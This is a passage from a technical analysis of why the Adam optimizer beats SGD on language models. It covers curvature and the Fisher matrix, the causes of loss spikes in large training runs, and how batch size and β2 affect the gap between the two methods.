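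The argument also allows a nonzero gradient at θ*, as long as its square is small compared with s². This condition is too loose, because v_t then contains (∇_i f(θ*))² + s²h_i², and s²h_i² can be far smaller than s². For example, if s = 1, the curvature h_i is 0.01 and the gradient at θ* is 0.1, the condition holds, but 99% of v_t comes from the gradient at θ* and 1% from the curvature.

### The missing noise

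The derivation averages squares of the exact gradient, but Adam squares a gradient estimate. With a noise scale of σ_i for a whole batch, v_t is therefore about

s²h_i² + σ_i².

The gradient noise can't be negligible, because it causes the scatter in the parameters. When SGD without momentum minimizes f = ½hx² with learning rate η and gradient noise of variance σ², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²σ², so the variance of x settles at ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). Multiplying by h² gives the mean square of the gradient without noise, which is ηh/(2 − ηh) times the noise variance. This curvature term is only 0.5% of the noise variance at ηh = 0.01, and equals it at ηh = 1, halfway to the point where SGD becomes unstable.

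So the noise that makes the updates independent is also much larger than the term that contains the curvature. The argument can hold only if the noise itself reflects curvature.

### Two exponents

The Fisher information matrix gives a reason to expect a link between Adam and Newton's method. For a model that outputs probabilities, this matrix averages products of gradient entries over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. For the usual losses, it equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian without the part due to the curvature of the network's outputs. The empirical Fisher matrix uses the labels in the data instead, and its diagonal is the mean squared gradient of single examples, which Adam's v_t estimates at a batch size of one.

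Suppose a model with a single score gives an event probability p, and the event's true frequency is q. The curvature of the loss is p(1 − p), and the mean squared gradient is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². When p = q = 0.9, both are 0.09. When p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the curvature is still 0.09, but the mean squared gradient is 0.73.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) warned that the empirical Fisher matrix is considerably less useful than the true Fisher as a measure of curvature. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) showed that the two matrices agree only if the model can represent the true distribution, has seen enough data for its size, and is at the minimum. In one small regression problem, dividing by the empirical Fisher gave steps nearly opposite to those from the true Fisher.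 They suggest that methods like Adam may work by adapting to gradient noise.

Adam doesn't reproduce Newton's method even when the noise variance is exactly proportional to the curvature. In that case, √v_t is proportional to the square root of the curvature, so Adam multiplies the gradient by h_i^(−1/2) instead of h_i^(−1). The table applies this to the earlier quadratic with curvatures of 100 and 1.

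| What dominates v_t | √v_t is proportional to | Condition number after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients at evenly scattered parameters | h_i | 1 |
| Noise whose variance follows curvature | √h_i | 10 |
| Equal noise in both coordinates | A constant | 100 |

Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, prove the square-root relation for linear regression with gradients from single examples, up to factors that depend on the loss. Their result with exact gradients is different. Their example has d linked coordinates, whose Hessian block has every entry equal to 1, and d separate coordinates, each with a curvature of 1. Every diagonal entry of the full Hessian is therefore 1, so dividing by the diagonal leaves plain gradient descent. Its learning rate can't exceed 2/d because the linked coordinates have a combined curvature of d.

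Adam does better on this problem. As the gradients shrink, the effective learning rate η/|g| rises to the stability limit, which is 2/d for the linked coordinates and 2 for the others. It then hovers there, and lowering η step by step reduces the error quickly. Adam has an advantage here because, unlike a diagonal Newton method, it reaches suitable learning rates that the diagonal of the Hessian doesn't provide.

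Meterez and colleagues found signs of both regimes in their language model. A group of large curvatures remained after Adam's scaling at batch sizes of 1 and 64 sequences, but not at 1,024. The group had about as many curvatures as the vocabulary had tokens (8,192), and most were in the output layer. The researchers think this is because Adam corrects only for the square root of curvature when batches are small, but for all of it when gradients are nearly exact.

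Liu, Bansal and colleagues cite experiments by Abreu and colleagues (2025) in which an actual Gauss–Newton method trained a language model in substantially fewer steps than Adam. If Adam were close to Newton's method in practice, the Gauss–Newton method would save few steps.

### Is the Hessian diagonal and constant?

Zhang's thesis summary from August 2026, *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, describes Hessians that become nearly block-diagonal during training, which is a weaker property than being diagonal. Each block covers the weights leading into one output neuron in most of a transformer's weight matrices, and one attention head in the query and key matrices. For a network with one hidden layer, random initial weights and Gaussian inputs, Zhang proves that the entries between blocks shrink relative to those within blocks as the number of classes C grows. The ratio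 of their mean squares falls as 1/C in the hidden layer and 1/C² in the output layer.

Most entries within a block can be far from zero, in which case the diagonal of H² no longer equals the square of the diagonal of H. If a block has 1,024 coordinates and every entry is 1, each diagonal entry of H² is 1,024. Every entry of the derivation's √v_t would then be 32, although the curvature along each coordinate is 1 and the block's largest curvature is 1,024. Adam did worse than full-batch gradient descent on random quadratics with dense Hessians in Zhang's experiments.

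Adam-mini, a method from the same thesis, averages v_t over each block, which removes at least 99.9% of Adam's separate denominators. It still performs as well as Adam or better. If Adam succeeded because it estimated the curvature of every coordinate, removing those denominators should make performance worse.

*Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) measured how uneven the curvature remains after Adam's scaling. On the problems where Adam stalled, the condition number after scaling was still between 10⁵ and 10⁶, whereas Newton's method would bring it to 1. These measurements come from cases where Adam failed, so they are weak evidence about a typical run.

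The curvature must also stay roughly constant over the steps that v_t averages, which is a poor assumption early in training and a reasonable one later. Meterez and colleagues built a quadratic model of the loss from the Gauss–Newton matrix and tested it by continuing training on it from saved checkpoints. In runs of about 2,860 steps at a batch size of 1,024 sequences, the quadratic predicted the drop in loss to within 10% for only about nine steps from checkpoints in the first 30% of the run, while v_t averaged over at least 20. From the checkpoint at 60%, it stayed that accurate for about 75 steps.

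### Spikes in Meta's training runs

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss that usually subsides. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 in 2022, according to *COPUS* (2026). Its developers restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. When they fed the skipped batches to the model later, no spike occurred, so the data alone were not the cause.

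*Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) supports this conclusion with a cleaner comparison. Changing only the random initial parameters, with the data in the same order, moved the spikes to different steps but left the ordinary fluctuations in the loss at the same steps.

Molybog and colleagues set out to reproduce the PaLM spikes with different hardware, code and data. They trained four models using AdamW with β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

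| Parameters | Layers | Embedding dimension | Batch size | Learning rate | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 10⁻⁴ | None |
| 30 billion | 36 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 10⁻⁴ | None |
| 65 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Moderate |
| 546 billion | 108 | 20,480 | 65,536 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Prominent |

The largest model recovered from most of its spikes within about a dozen iterations, without skipping batches.

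They also plotted the distribution of Adam's updates over the parameters of single layers. In healthy training, the plots showed one bell-shaped peak, as their model of persistent and fresh gradients predicts when ρ is small. While the loss stalled or diverged, some layers showed two peaks, one on each side of zero, though most still had one. The number of two-peaked layers grew as the larger models trained, while the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models had none.

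Four runs aren't enough to separate the possible causes, because size, depth, batch size and learning rate changed together. The 30- and 65-billion-parameter runs come closest to a controlled comparison, since both used batches of 8,192 and the same embedding dimension. Only the deeper model was unstable, so batch size can't be the whole explanation.

According to the caption of one set of plots, the peaks lie at β1/√β2, or about ±0.92, instead of the ±1 that the usual update rules give for a constant gradient. If the measured peaks do lie near ±0.92, leftover noise could be the reason, since the persistent-and-fresh model gives that value when ρ is about 2.4. A gradient that shrinks by 0.65% per iteration would have the same effect.

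### How a spike unfolds, according to Molybog and colleagues

They describe a spike in nine stages, which come down to this:

- An early layer learns good features, and its gradients shrink far below ε.
- Since ε now dominates the denominator, the layer almost stops moving. A gradient entry of 10⁻¹⁰ produces a step of about 1% of the learning rate.
- With frozen parameters and large batches, the layer's gradients barely change between iterations. The ratio m_t/√v_t becomes two-peaked, but ε keeps the actual updates near zero.
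- The other layers keep learning. Eventually a batch arrives for which the frozen layer's features no longer fit, and its gradient jumps above ε.
- All of the layer's parameters suddenly take steps comparable to the full learning rate. The loss rises, the gradients grow further, and the instability feeds itself.
- The gradients begin to vary widely, the updates return to a single peak, and the loss usually falls again.

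Skipping the batch that causes the jump avoids the chain reaction, which would explain why the method worked for PaLM.

Measurements around two spikes in the largest model fit much of this account. Gradients in the early layers were orders of magnitude smaller than elsewhere, and in four layers the length of the whole gradient vector was well below 10⁻⁸. Each layer has about 5 billion parameters, so a vector of length 10⁻⁸ has a typical entry of about 10⁻¹³. The early layers' gradients rose one iteration before the loss did.

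Snapshots of the token embedding layer show the limits of this account. The layer looked much the same at iteration 150,000, after the loss had recovered from one spike, and at iteration 150,500, after another spike had left the loss stuck at a higher level. Molybog and colleagues do not settle what determines whether the loss recovers. They also saw layers switch between one peak and two without a loss spike.

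The updates may form two peaks even if earlier gradients are uncorrelated. Suppose m_t and v_t are both near zero when a large gradient g arrives. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, m_t becomes 0.1g and √v_t becomes 0.22|g|, so every coordinate moves by about 45% of the learning rate, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Because v_t had collapsed, the two peaks appear in a single step, whether the earlier tiny gradients were persistent or random.

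### Do correlated gradients force a tiny learning rate?

Molybog and colleagues go further and argue that without time independence, Adam diverges unless the learning rate falls as 1/n, where n is the number of parameters. For the largest model that would be around 10⁻¹². They start from the condition for a step to lower the loss, where u is the update before multiplication by −η:

∇f·u > (η/2) uᵀHu.

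For an exact, unchanging gradient, u is the sign of ∇f, apart from their factor of 0.92, and the left side is ‖∇f‖₁. They treat u as a random direction relative to the Hessian, which makes uᵀHu about n times the mean eigenvalue. The learning rate must then be below

2‖∇f‖₁ / (n × mean eigenvalue).

The ratio ‖∇f‖₁/n is the average size of a gradient entry, so it need not shrink as the model grows. The factor 1/n comes from a separate assumption that the mean eigenvalue of H is proportional to n. This assumption is derived by modelling H as the square of a random symmetric matrix, and the entries of H are described as being of order 1. But the mean eigenvalue of any square matrix equals the mean of its diagonal entries, so if those entries are of order 1, the mean eigenvalue is too, and the factor 1/n disappears.

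The claim that a random vector is almost orthogonal to its sign in high dimensions doesn't hold in general either. The cosine of the angle between a vector g and its sign is ‖g‖₁/(√n‖g‖₂), the square root of the density φ. For a Gaussian vector, the cosine is about 0.80 in any large dimension, which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. The two are nearly orthogonal only if a few entries dominate the gradient.

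Noise does not relax the condition much either. In the model with persistent and fresh parts, the limit from the same inequality is the noise-free limit times ρ√(1 + ρ²)/(ρ² + 0.053), a factor of about 0.2 at ρ = 0.01, 0.9 at ρ = 0.05 and 2.2 at ρ = 0.23. The nearly independent gradients at ρ = 0.01 therefore require a lower learning rate than perfectly correlated ones.

Treating the update as a random direction is doubtful, because near a minimum the gradient is HΔ, which is weighted towards directions of high curvature. This can make uᵀHu much larger than it would be for a random direction. But the resulting limit depends on the largest curvatures, and gradient descent has a similar limit.

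Full-batch training is the most direct counterexample. If the argument were right, Adam would fail there, but it trains small transformers well with exact gradients. Molybog and colleagues also acknowledge that blaming Adam would require observing another algorithm, such as SGD, in a similar setup, and they had no such run.

### When v_t is out of date

Another explanation does not depend on correlation between gradients. If a layer's gradients have been small for a long time, v_t is small too, so when the gradients suddenly grow, Adam divides by a number that is far too small.

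*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) tested this on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Spikes became more common with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. They disappeared when β2 was low enough, although too low a β2 slowed learning.

The study detected an outdated v_t by computing the root mean square of g_t/√v_t over a layer's parameters. This quantity is around 1 when v_t is up to date and can't exceed 1/√(1 − β2), which is 32 for β2 = 0.999 and 4.5 for β2 = 0.95. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight iterations after the quantity jumped in the patch embedding, the layer that first processes the image. By chance, a spike would follow such a jump only 1% of the time. Other layers of the transformer didn't show the same relationship.

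The study's remedy was to divide a layer's learning rate by this quantity whenever the quantity exceeded 1. On the largest model, this removed the instability and gave better accuracy than clipping the gradient norm.

Meterez and colleagues describe how, in a language model, the entries of v_t for a rare token's embedding decay towards zero while the token is absent from the batches, so that its return can cause a loss spike. The same can happen with neurons that rarely activate. When the researchers froze v_t at its value from a checkpoint, nearly all their runs diverged unless they first removed the most extreme 1% of sequences. Ordinary Adam is less vulnerable because it adds the new gradient to v_t before taking the step, which limits the step's size.

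A lagging v_t is a less convincing explanation for spikes that occur when the batch size and learning rate increase during training, although *COPUS* uses it to explain them. A larger batch has less noise, so an outdated v_t is too large at that point and makes the updates smaller than an up-to-date v_t would. If the batch grows fourfold and the learning rate doubles, the effective learning rate doubles at once and reaches four times its old value only when v_t has caught up. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) likewise concludes that, because of the lag, a square-root increase in the learning rate may be slightly too small at such a transition.

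### Crossing the stability threshold

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) connects the outdated v_t to curvature. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the largest curvature exceeds 2/η. For Adam, the relevant curvature is that of the Hessian divided by √v_t + ε and multiplied by (1 − β1)/(1 + β1) to account for momentum. Even if the Hessian never changes, this quantity rises as the gradients and v_t shrink.

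The instability can be seen on f = ½θ², where gradient descent is stable for any learning rate below 2. Adam with β1 = 0.9 becomes unstable once η/√v_t exceeds 2 × 1.9/0.1 = 38, which eventually happens even with a very small η. In a run with β2 = 0.99, Adam crossed this threshold at iteration 782, and the gradient began to grow. But v_t increases only when g_t² is larger than v_t, so it kept shrinking until iteration 845, by which time the loss had spiked. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, v_t followed the gradient closely, and the loss only oscillated.

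In larger models, scaled curvature above the threshold in one direction isn't enough to cause a spike, because the gradient may point elsewhere. Bai and colleagues therefore measured the scaled curvature along the gradient. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, this curvature stayed above the threshold for three consecutive steps at each of seven spikes and at no other time. A language model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, had several spikes at β2 = 0.999 and fewer at lower values of β2. Before a representative spike, gradients in some layers had become very small, as in Meta's runs.

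Spikes don't require Adam, though, since plain gradient descent produced two in one of the paper's small networks. The paper's proofs cover a one-dimensional quadratic, and most of its curvature measurements used full-batch gradients.

### What the explanations predict

| Explanation | Lower β2 | Larger ε | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent gradients in frozen layers | Little effect | More frozen layers | More spikes |
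| Outdated v_t | Fewer spikes | Fewer spikes | More spikes |
| Scaled curvature above the threshold | Fewer spikes | Fewer spikes | More spikes |

Changing the batch size doesn't distinguish between them, because larger batches both make gradients more persistent and reduce the noise that would otherwise keep v_t from collapsing.

The experiments on β2 support the last two explanations, which largely describe the same mechanism. In the model of Molybog and colleagues, β2 hardly affects the number of peaks. They did expect lower values of β1 and β2 to help, but because they mistakenly thought that lower values average over more iterations.

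Their data still pose a problem for the rival accounts, because Meta's largest model spiked often at β2 = 0.95, which Bai and colleagues regard as a remedy. The frozen layers may explain the spikes. When √v_t is far below ε, Adam acts like SGD with momentum at a learning rate of η/ε, which was 2 × 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁸ = 2,000 in that run. With β1 = 0.9, this is stable only for curvatures below 0.019, whatever the value of β2. Nobody has published the curvature of those layers, and Bai and colleagues note that such measurements require a lot of computation beyond 200 million parameters.

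The proposed remedies change ε in opposite directions. Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering it, or setting it to zero, so that layers never freeze. In preliminary high-precision experiments, lowering ε or resetting Adam's averages whenever the updates changed shape prevented the two peaks from forming. Bai and colleagues raised ε to 0.1 at the start of a spike in a small network, which eliminated the instability. Both could work, since a small ε keeps early layers learning and a large one lowers η/ε. No one has compared them on a model as large as those that prompted the theory.

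Spikes remain common in large runs. *K2-V2* (2025) found the vast majority in the first 40% of training and attributed them partly to lagging moment estimates. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers models of up to 375 billion parameters, only 52% of the spikes in the 32-billion-parameter model came that early. The gradient norm was little help in predicting them, which makes sense if they start in a few layers that contribute almost nothing to the norm. Low-precision arithmetic may be a separate cause, as *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) links some spikes to rounding errors combined with growing output scores. The spikes on ½θ² show that spikes can also occur without rounding errors.

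Lowering β2 can also make Adam diverge to infinity, which Zhang's thesis proves can happen if β2 is too small for the number of batches n in the dataset. In its example, one batch has the loss ½(1 + (n − 1)a)x² and the others have −½ax², with a > 0. The average is x²/(2n), which has its minimum at zero. With β1 = β2 = 0 and n = 10, Adam moves away from zero on nine batches out of ten. A larger β2 restores the weight of the one batch that moves Adam toward zero.

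For a fixed dataset, smaller batches mean a larger n, so they need a larger β2, and an experiment on MNIST showed the same trend. The spike experiments suggest that large batches need a smaller β2. Both results fit a rule that Zhang cites from Marek and colleagues (2025), which replaces β2 with β2^(B₂/B₁) when the batch size changes from B₁ to B₂. Doubling the batch size then changes β2 from 0.95 to about 0.90, and v_t keeps averaging over roughly the same number of tokens.

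## What happens to the gap when the batch size changes

A larger batch leaves the expected gradient unchanged but reduces the noise around it, so changing the batch size tests both kinds of explanation. If Adam does better than SGD because it handles noise well, its lead should shrink with larger batches and disappear in full-batch training. If Adam relies on gradients being independent across iterations, large batches should hurt it, as Molybog and colleagues predicted.

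Researchers usually fix the total number of training tokens, so a batch 16 times as large leaves a sixteenth as many steps. If the gap between Adam and SGD widens as the batch grows, the reason may be only that SGD needs more steps than Adam. Comparing runs with the same number of steps avoids this problem, but the runs with larger batches then use more data.

### Full-batch experiments in 2021 and 2023

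Chen, Kunstner and Schmidt ran an early version of this test in *Heavy-tailed noise does not explain the gap between SGD and Adam* (2021). They increased the batch size when training transformers to see whether heavy-tailed noise causes the gap or merely accompanies it, and concluded that noise was not the major factor.

In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) increased the batch size up to the whole dataset on three text tasks and, for comparison, two image tasks. The batch sizes below count sequences for the first two text tasks and question–answer pairs for SQuAD.

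| Text task and model | Smallest batch | Steps | Full batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, two-layer transformer | 16 | 165,900 | 26,520 | 3,200 |
| WikiText-2, Transformer-XL | 20 | 32,600 | 16,240 | 320 |
| SQuAD, fine-tuning DistilBERT | 32 | 13,705 | 87,680 | 60 |

Each run used a constant learning rate, tuned separately for each batch size, and was repeated with three random seeds. Momentum was either 0 or 0.9, β2 was 0.999, and SGD's gradients were not clipped.

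In full-batch training, the gap on the text tasks was at least as large as with small batches. Because the full-batch runs were much shorter, Kunstner and colleagues also compared losses after similar numbers of steps. The comparison is cleanest on Penn Treebank, where all five batch sizes had between 3,200 and 3,320 steps, and the gap still grew with batch size. Adam made faster progress per step as the noise fell. SGD's loss followed nearly the same path at most batch sizes, though reducing the noise should have helped if noise had been holding SGD back.

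Two of the models also had randomness from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Kunstner and colleagues repeated the full-batch runs without dropout and found the same pattern.

The experiments also included sign descent and normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length. With small batches, sign descent was sometimes worse than SGD. In full-batch training with momentum, it closed most of the gap to Adam and beat Adam on some problems. Normalized gradient descent also improved on SGD but stopped benefiting from larger batches sooner.

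Normalized gradient descent fell short of Adam even with no noise to produce outliers. Norm clipping with a very low threshold shrinks every gradient to the same length, which makes it equivalent to normalized gradient descent with a smaller learning rate. Clipping gradients this way would therefore not have let SGD keep up with Adam.

The experiments ran for only sixty steps, which covers just the start of training, and a learning rate that rises and then falls might have helped SGD. The pattern also didn't hold for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where SGD gained as much from larger batches as Adam did.

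### Language models with small batches

In 2025, two groups looked for conditions under which SGD trains language models well. Srećković and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on 1.3 billion tokens from the SlimPajama text dataset, using sequences of 512 tokens. They tuned the learning rate and momentum and clipped gradients for both Adam and SGD. The table shows the best perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on held-out text. The last column gives the difference in loss.

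| Batch size | Steps | Adam's perplexity | SGD's perplexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 39,700 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.067 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.160 |
| 1,024 | 2,500 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.809 |

Adam did about equally well at all three batch sizes, so nearly all of the change in the gap comes from SGD. Adam's best learning rate rose from 0.001 at the smallest batch size to 0.005 at the largest. SGD's best learning rate was 0.5 at the smallest and largest batch sizes and 1 at the middle one, so at the largest batch size no increase in learning rate offset the smaller number of steps.

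In further runs, Srećković and colleagues varied the batch size from 8 to 1,024 and the training length from 2,500 to 160,000 steps. With a fixed number of tokens, SGD became steadily worse as batches grew, while Adam improved up to a point. With a fixed number of steps, the gap also grew with batch size, but it shrank as training continued. SGD can therefore still learn with large batches, but it learns slowly. They estimate that SGD's critical batch size, beyond which larger batches stop saving steps, is close to 1.

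A simple quadratic shows why the number of steps matters so much. At the highest stable learning rate, each step of SGD without momentum removes 0.02% of the remaining error in a direction whose curvature is a ten-thousandth of the largest. In that direction, 61% of the error remains after 2,500 steps and 0.04% after 39,700. Smaller batches help here because they allow more steps, provided the added noise doesn't force the learning rate down too far.

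This may also explain a result on rare tokens. Srećković and colleagues divided the vocabulary into ten groups by frequency. At a batch size of 1,024, SGD was behind Adam on every group and furthest behind on rare tokens, but at 64 the rare tokens no longer stood out. They conclude that class imbalance alone doesn't create a gap. That is compatible with the earlier argument that SGD learns rare tokens slowly but eventually learns them.

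With batches of only 16,384 tokens, SGD finished ahead of Adam on a 410-million-parameter model after 500,000 steps and on a 1-billion-parameter model after 850,000. However, β2 stayed at 0.95 in these runs, which may have put Adam at a disadvantage.

### Retuning β2 for small batches

With β2 = 0.95, a gradient's weight in v_t halves about every 13.5 steps. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) expresses this half-life in tokens and recommends keeping it constant when the batch size changes. The scaling rule for β2 mentioned in connection with loss spikes is based on this recommendation.

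The largest model they trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters. Its baseline was a GPT-3 recipe with β2 = 0.95 and batches of about a million tokens, which gives a half-life of 14 million tokens. In the two long runs of Srećković and colleagues, the half-life was only about 220,000 tokens. Matching the GPT-3 recipe's half-life would have required a β2 of about 0.9992 in those runs.

The choice of β2 can change conclusions about batch size. Marek and colleagues reproduced an earlier experiment in which Adam did worse with batches of 16 and 32 sequences than with 128 and 256. When they adjusted β2 to keep the half-life constant, the small batches did as well as the large ones.

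Their main experiment trained a model with 30 million active parameters on 600 million tokens, using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. They tuned SGD, Adam, Muon and Adafactor (a relative of Adam that needs less memory) in more than 3,000 runs. All four did best at the smallest batch size, where their losses were similar, and the differences grew with batch size.

SGD had no momentum in these experiments, which exaggerates how badly it does with large batches, where momentum matters most. The number of steps also fell from about 1.2 million at a batch size of 1 to fewer than 300 at 4,096.

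On larger models, Marek and colleagues compared methods at a batch size of 1 with AdamW at 512:

| Method at batch size 1 | 124 million parameters, tuned AdamW baseline | 1.3 billion parameters, untuned AdamW baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SGD without momentum | Slightly worse | About equal |
| Adam with rescaled β2 | About equal | Better |

The paper describes SGD as competitive at the billion-parameter scale, but its experiments at that scale tested four learning rates for SGD while keeping the published settings for the AdamW baseline. At batch size 1, Adam also did better than SGD on both models, even with no tuning on the larger one. So with a suitable β2, the gap nearly closes at small batch sizes, but these experiments do not show SGD overtaking Adam.

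Marek and colleagues suggest that large batches make training harder because there are fewer steps, so each must cover more distance. A long step relies on the gradient remaining informative far from where it was computed, and it can overshoot in steep directions. However, batch sizes of 1 and 2 reduced hardware utilization by roughly 30–70%.

### Direction or length of the step

Srećković and colleagues used grafting to find out what goes wrong for SGD at a batch size of 1,024. Grafting takes the direction of a step from one method and its length from another. For example, if SGD's step is (10, 0.01) and Adam's is (1, 1), SGD's length with Adam's direction gives about (7.1, 7.1), and Adam's length with SGD's direction gives about (1.4, 0.0014).

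With the learning rate retuned for each combination, steps with Adam's direction and SGD's length performed about as well as Adam, while steps with SGD's direction and Adam's length performed about as badly as SGD. Adam's advantage at large batch sizes therefore comes from the direction of its steps, not from a limit on their total length. This agrees with the weaker results of normalized gradient descent in full-batch training.

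Direction here includes how the total movement is divided between layers. Giving each layer its own SGD learning rate would also change the direction, so grafting can't show whether Adam needs a separate scale for every coordinate.

Another experiment changed the update direction by capping the largest 5%, 10% or 20% of entries in SGD's momentum average. This narrowed the gap without closing it, and the percentage capped made little difference. Normalization layers had the highest share of capped entries, but capping affected all layers.

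Norm clipping with a threshold of 1 took effect more often with large batches than with small ones. One would expect the opposite if clipping mainly removed outliers due to noise, because larger batches average those outliers away.

### Why sign-based methods gain from lower noise

Suppose the true gradient in one coordinate is μ and the noise from a single example is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A batch of B examples has noise of σ/√B. SGD's average step is ημ at every batch size. SignSGD's average step is η times the probability of a correct sign minus the probability of a wrong one, which equals

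η erf(√(B/2) μ/σ),

where erf is the error function. As long as noise dominates, this is about 0.8η√B μ/σ. The table gives the average step for μ/σ = 0.01.

| Batch size | SignSGD's average step, as a share of the learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 3.2% |
| 256 | 12.7% |
| 4,096 | 47.8% |
| 65,536 | 99.0% |

Until the sign is nearly always right, a batch 16 times as large makes the average step four times as long, which is the √B speedup. If the noise were heavy-tailed with p = 1.5 and shrank only as B^(−1/3), the speedup would be B^(1/3).

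*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same dependence on noise from stochastic differential equations. These equations approximate many small steps as continuous motion with an average drift and a random part. Noise affects only the random part in SGD's equation, but it also slows the drift in SignSGD's.

When the loss is strongly convex, noise slows SignSGD's convergence near the minimum, where noise dominates, but it doesn't slow SGD's. The loss that remains at the end is roughly proportional to the noise for SignSGD and to the square of the noise for SGD. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise, so at a fixed learning rate SignSGD converges about twice as fast and its remaining loss halves. SGD converges no faster, but its remaining loss falls to a quarter.

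When the number of tokens is fixed, a batch 16 times as large leaves a sixteenth of the steps. The larger batch makes SignSGD's signs more reliable, which recovers a factor of four, so SignSGD needs a learning rate only four times as high to cover the same distance. SGD needs one 16 times as high, which may be unstable in steep directions. In experiments by Srećković and colleagues, Adam's best learning rate rose fivefold over this range, close to the predicted fourfold. Marek and colleagues found a much slower increase, by a factor of about 3 between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, where a square-root rule would give 32. The theory for SignSGD therefore describes Adam only roughly.

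Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues checked their equations mostly on small networks, including a transformer trained on MNIST. Srećković and colleagues found a similar effect on the quadratics with nine curvatures described earlier, where larger batches helped Adam and SignSGD but not SGD. This happened whether each block held similar or mixed curvatures, but the gap was wider when they were similar. The dependence on batch size therefore doesn't require a transformer, although uneven curvature between blocks strengthens it.

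### The crossover batch size

Zhang and colleagues, who measured the gap of 0.312 on a 50-million-parameter GPT, extended the comparison to images, genomes and molecules in 2026. For each kind of data, they trained a transformer and another type of network on a fixed number of training examples. Larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam in every case. They call the batch size at which Adam overtakes SGD the crossover batch size.

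The batch size at which the crossover occurs depends on both the data and the architecture. It was highest for models trained on ImageNet21K, which fits SGD's long record of success on images. A GPT with 250 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens also had a crossover, and adding weight decay didn't remove the trend.

Two cases had no crossover in the range tested:

- On the human genome with one token per nucleotide, Adam was ahead even at a batch size of 1, which is 1,024 nucleotides.
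- On ImageNet21K, SGD was still ahead with ResNet50 at a batch size of 65,536. Four passes over about 13 million images took only about 800 steps, so a small number of steps doesn't always favor Adam.

Zhang and colleagues tied β1 and β2 together in most of these runs, which hurts Adam at small batch sizes. When they tuned β2 separately for the 50-million-parameter GPT, SGD's lead at those sizes largely disappeared. Adam matched SGD with β2 = 0.999 at a batch size of 16 and β2 = 0.9999 at a batch size of 1. The crossover on this model is therefore partly a result of tying β1 and β2. The genome result doesn't have this problem, because tuning β2 separately could only have increased Adam's lead.

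When β2 is near 1, Adam resembles SGD with a separate, slowly changing learning rate for each parameter, because v_t changes slowly but still differs between coordinates. Explaining the improvement by saying that Adam is then essentially SGD therefore goes too far. The slow change in v_t rules out quick reactions to outliers as the source of Adam's good results at small batch sizes, but it doesn't rule out per-coordinate scaling.

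They also tested longer training at a fixed batch size. When they trained an image transformer for up to 16 passes over the data, the gap shrank towards zero, whichever method was ahead at first. On 10 million tokens of simple stories, repeated 80 times, SGD was slower than Adam but also brought the loss close to zero.

In single-pass training on web text, the gap persisted. Zhang and colleagues trained one model with Adam and saved it after 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the run. From each point, they continued with either SGD or Adam while lowering the learning rate. Adam reached a lower loss every time, so SGD does worse later in training as well as at the start.

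### A model based on convergence bounds

To explain the crossover, Zhang and colleagues compare upper bounds for two simpler methods. Normalized SGD with momentum represents clipped SGD, and SignSGD with momentum represents Adam. With tuned settings and without constant factors, the bound on the gradient for both methods is

(LΔ)^(1/4) √(ρσ) / N^(1/4) + (ρσ)² / √(LΔNB) + (LΔ)^(3/4) B / (√(ρσ) N^(3/4)).

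N is the total number of examples, Δ is how far the loss starts above its lowest value, and σ is the noise from a single example. For normalized SGD, ρ is 1 and L is L₂, the usual smoothness constant. For SignSGD, ρ is √d and L is L_∞, the constant for ℓ∞-smoothness, which lies between L₂ and dL₂.

Only the last term grows with the batch size B, because larger batches leave fewer steps. SignSGD's version of this term is (L_∞/L₂)^(3/4)/d^(1/4) times as large as that of normalized SGD. This leads to two cases:

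- If L_∞/L₂ is below d^(1/3), the term grows more slowly for SignSGD. Its bound is then lower either at every batch size or above a crossover.
- If L_∞/L₂ is above d^(1/3), normalized SGD has the lower bound at every batch size.

For a quadratic with curvatures L₂, L₂/2^s, L₂/3^s and so on, L_∞ is the sum of all the curvatures. If d = 1,000, then d^(1/3) = 10. With s = 1, the ratio L_∞/L₂ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, which is below 10. With L₂ = 1, Δ = 10, σ = 0.1 and N = 1 million, the formula gives a crossover at a batch size of about 1,340. With s = 0.5, the curvatures fall off more slowly and the ratio is about 62, so normalized SGD has the smaller bound at every batch size. For large d, the dividing line between these two cases is s = 2/3.

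The model matches the observed pattern, but it doesn't establish that a crossover must occur. Before tuning, the bound for a run of K steps is

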